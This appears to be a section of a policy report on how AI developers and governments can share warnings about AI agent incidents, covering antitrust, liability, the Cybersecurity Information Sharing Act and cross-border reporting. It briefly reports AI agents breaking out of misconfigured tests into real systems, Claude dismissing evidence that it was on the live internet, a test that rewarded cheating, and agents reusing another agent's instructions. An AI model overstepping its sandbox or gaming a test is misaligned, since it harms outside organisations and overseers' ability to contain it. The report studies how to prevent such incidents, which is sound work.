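Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than companies fear. It mainly targets coordination between rivals on prices, output or product launches, and sharing a warning about a badly configured test involves none of these. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

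An agreement to slow down is riskier, because rivals that agree on how fast to release products could be restricting competition, even for a good reason. On 4 September the legislators behind the three state AI laws asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which outsiders would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Companies should keep those talks separate from the channel they use for warnings, or lawyers may restrict both.

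Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a useful warning rarely has to explain how a developer trained its model. A confidentiality agreement can cover the exceptions. Data protection law matters mostly for transcripts, which may include personal information that an agent copied from a victim. The sender can usually remove this information, because a warning that an agent opened a customer database is useful to another developer without the customers' identities.

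Liability is a harder problem. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary cybersecurity company making similar mistakes could face lawsuits and regulatory action. A written warning to rivals could become evidence in such a case. Receiving a warning is also risky, because a company that ignored it could no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem.

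The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with many of these problems. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the flaw an intruder used or the way it got past a security control. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that follows the law's procedures gets several protections:

- competitors can exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law, though they still can't fix prices or divide up customers;
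- nobody can sue the company for sharing the information, though they can still sue it over the break-in;
- information it gives the federal government can keep its status as a trade secret and is exempt from public records requests;
- authorities generally can't use the information to take enforcement action against its lawful activities.

Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

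The law would probably protect a message listing the systems an agent attacked and the weaknesses it used. It is less clear that the law would protect an explanation of why Claude had dismissed the evidence that it was on the real internet, or of how a test had rewarded cheating. Other developers would need that information most, but it is more about the model and the test than about a threat to a network. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the causes of AI incidents to the definition.

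The protection is also unreliable. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, when its ten-year term ended. Congress revived it in November and, in early 2026, extended it only to 30 September of that year. Companies relying on the law need to check that it is in force each time they share information, so their lawyers are unlikely to approve a permanent warning system that depends on it.

### A proposal for sharing with trusted recipients

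Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest deciding in advance who may receive which information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. Only governments would also learn about current and planned training runs, including the computing power, data and methods involved.

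A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to join. Recipients would also have to qualify. A government body, for example, would need good security, technical skill, the power to act and enough independence to use that power impartially.

Under this proposal, developers could at first take part voluntarily. To make their commitment credible, they could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Reports to other companies could leave out the developer's name, but the government would still see it. Legislators could later make the system compulsory, protect those who report from liability, fund the agencies that read the reports, and penalise companies for false reports.

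Starting voluntarily lets companies test the system before legislators settle the details. But the first participants would probably be the companies that already disclose the most. Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers may hold back unless they know their rivals will join.

The rule on contributing also needs an exception for urgent dangers. If a company that refuses to join is about to run its model in a faulty test, withholding the warning would put the organisations its model might attack at risk. Everyone who may be affected should get a short warning, but members could keep the longer analysis to themselves.

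Kolt and colleagues want developers to inform trusted recipients, not necessarily the public. Kolt and two other contributors did the work at Google DeepMind, and Google's later decision not to announce the Gemini break-ins doesn't contradict the proposal. If Google told the victims and the right authorities, the remaining gap was that it had no duty to tell other developers.

### Can authorities pass reports to one another?

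California and New York will have little need to exchange companies' initial reports, because from January 2027 a developer covered by both laws must send one to each state. It would be more useful for them to exchange follow-up questions, reports from the public and the results of investigations. SB 53 lets Cal OES share incident reports with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but in a California law that phrase would normally mean California's own agencies. New York's officials might therefore have to ask the company for a report or rely on the federal government to pass it on.

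The rules on sharing are tighter for summaries of the risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing these summaries, arguing that the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security. A summary could describe a serious new hacking ability and remain, as they put it, "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

California has the most to gain from the EU's AI Office. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, while California's officials said it fell below their reporting threshold. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. A US federal agency could sign such an agreement, but it is less certain that California's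 emergency services office would count as another country's regulator. Sending information from California to the EU would be harder still, because SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among those that may receive reports.

California could avoid much of this by requiring developers to send Cal OES a copy of any incident report they file with the AI Office. No government would have to release another's secrets. But companies might tell the AI Office less if they knew that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, could read the reports too. Limiting how the copies can be used in court would reduce that risk.

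Authorities also need to know when two reports describe the same event. The OECD's common reporting framework, with its 29 criteria, could help them compare reports written under different laws. Authorities should also record any outside contractor and test environment involved, because details that connect incidents are easily lost. For example, the AI-written summary of *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), in the OECD's public monitor, attributes the breaches to "misconfigured test environments" without naming Irregular. An official who saw four entries like this might conclude that four companies had made separate mistakes.

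Few governments appear ready for such exchanges. The World Internet Conference names cross-border information exchange as one of the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed. The assessment used only public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The US announced the agreement on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could prevent misunderstandings. The public did not learn whose agents had broken into Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government. A quick message that a private company had lost control of a test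 could have calmed them, provided they believed it.

To make the channel useful, the two governments would need to agree on which incidents to report. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident happens to notify any other country the radiation might affect. A similar rule for AI could cover any agent that enters a system in the other country without permission. It would work only if developers first reported these incidents to their own government. US federal law doesn't require them to, so the US government might learn about an incident involving an American agent from the Chinese government.

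### Could the details help attackers?

People who read a report on a successful break-in may learn how to repeat it. AI agents can learn from such details too. In AISI's tests, some agents learned from instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious outsiders could intercept reports, and that even approved recipients might misuse them.

These are good reasons to restrict some information, but they wouldn't have justified silence about Irregular's tests. The main lessons were to check whether test machines can reach the internet and whether an invented company name belongs to anyone. According to Anthropic, Claude got in using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Attackers already know these techniques. Anthropic even promised to publish a lightly edited transcript of how Claude had built its harmful package.

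Developers need to take more care when sharing information about a newly discovered software flaw. Until the software's maker has a fix, they can warn each other that agents are escaping through a particular kind of software, without explaining how. This is less useful than the full details, but it would let other developers disconnect the software or watch it more closely.

The objection is strongest for biology. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus more infectious, the method could do harm for many years, and no software update would fix it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers send information about such capabilities to only some of the participating government bodies. Other developers could learn which safeguard had failed and how to test their own, without seeing the model's answer.

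Secrecy has a downside too, because outsiders can't correct an account they never see. Arnold and Llerena found that academics, bloggers and employees of rival developers had raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack within days. These outsiders could do so without the attack code because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published the basic facts.
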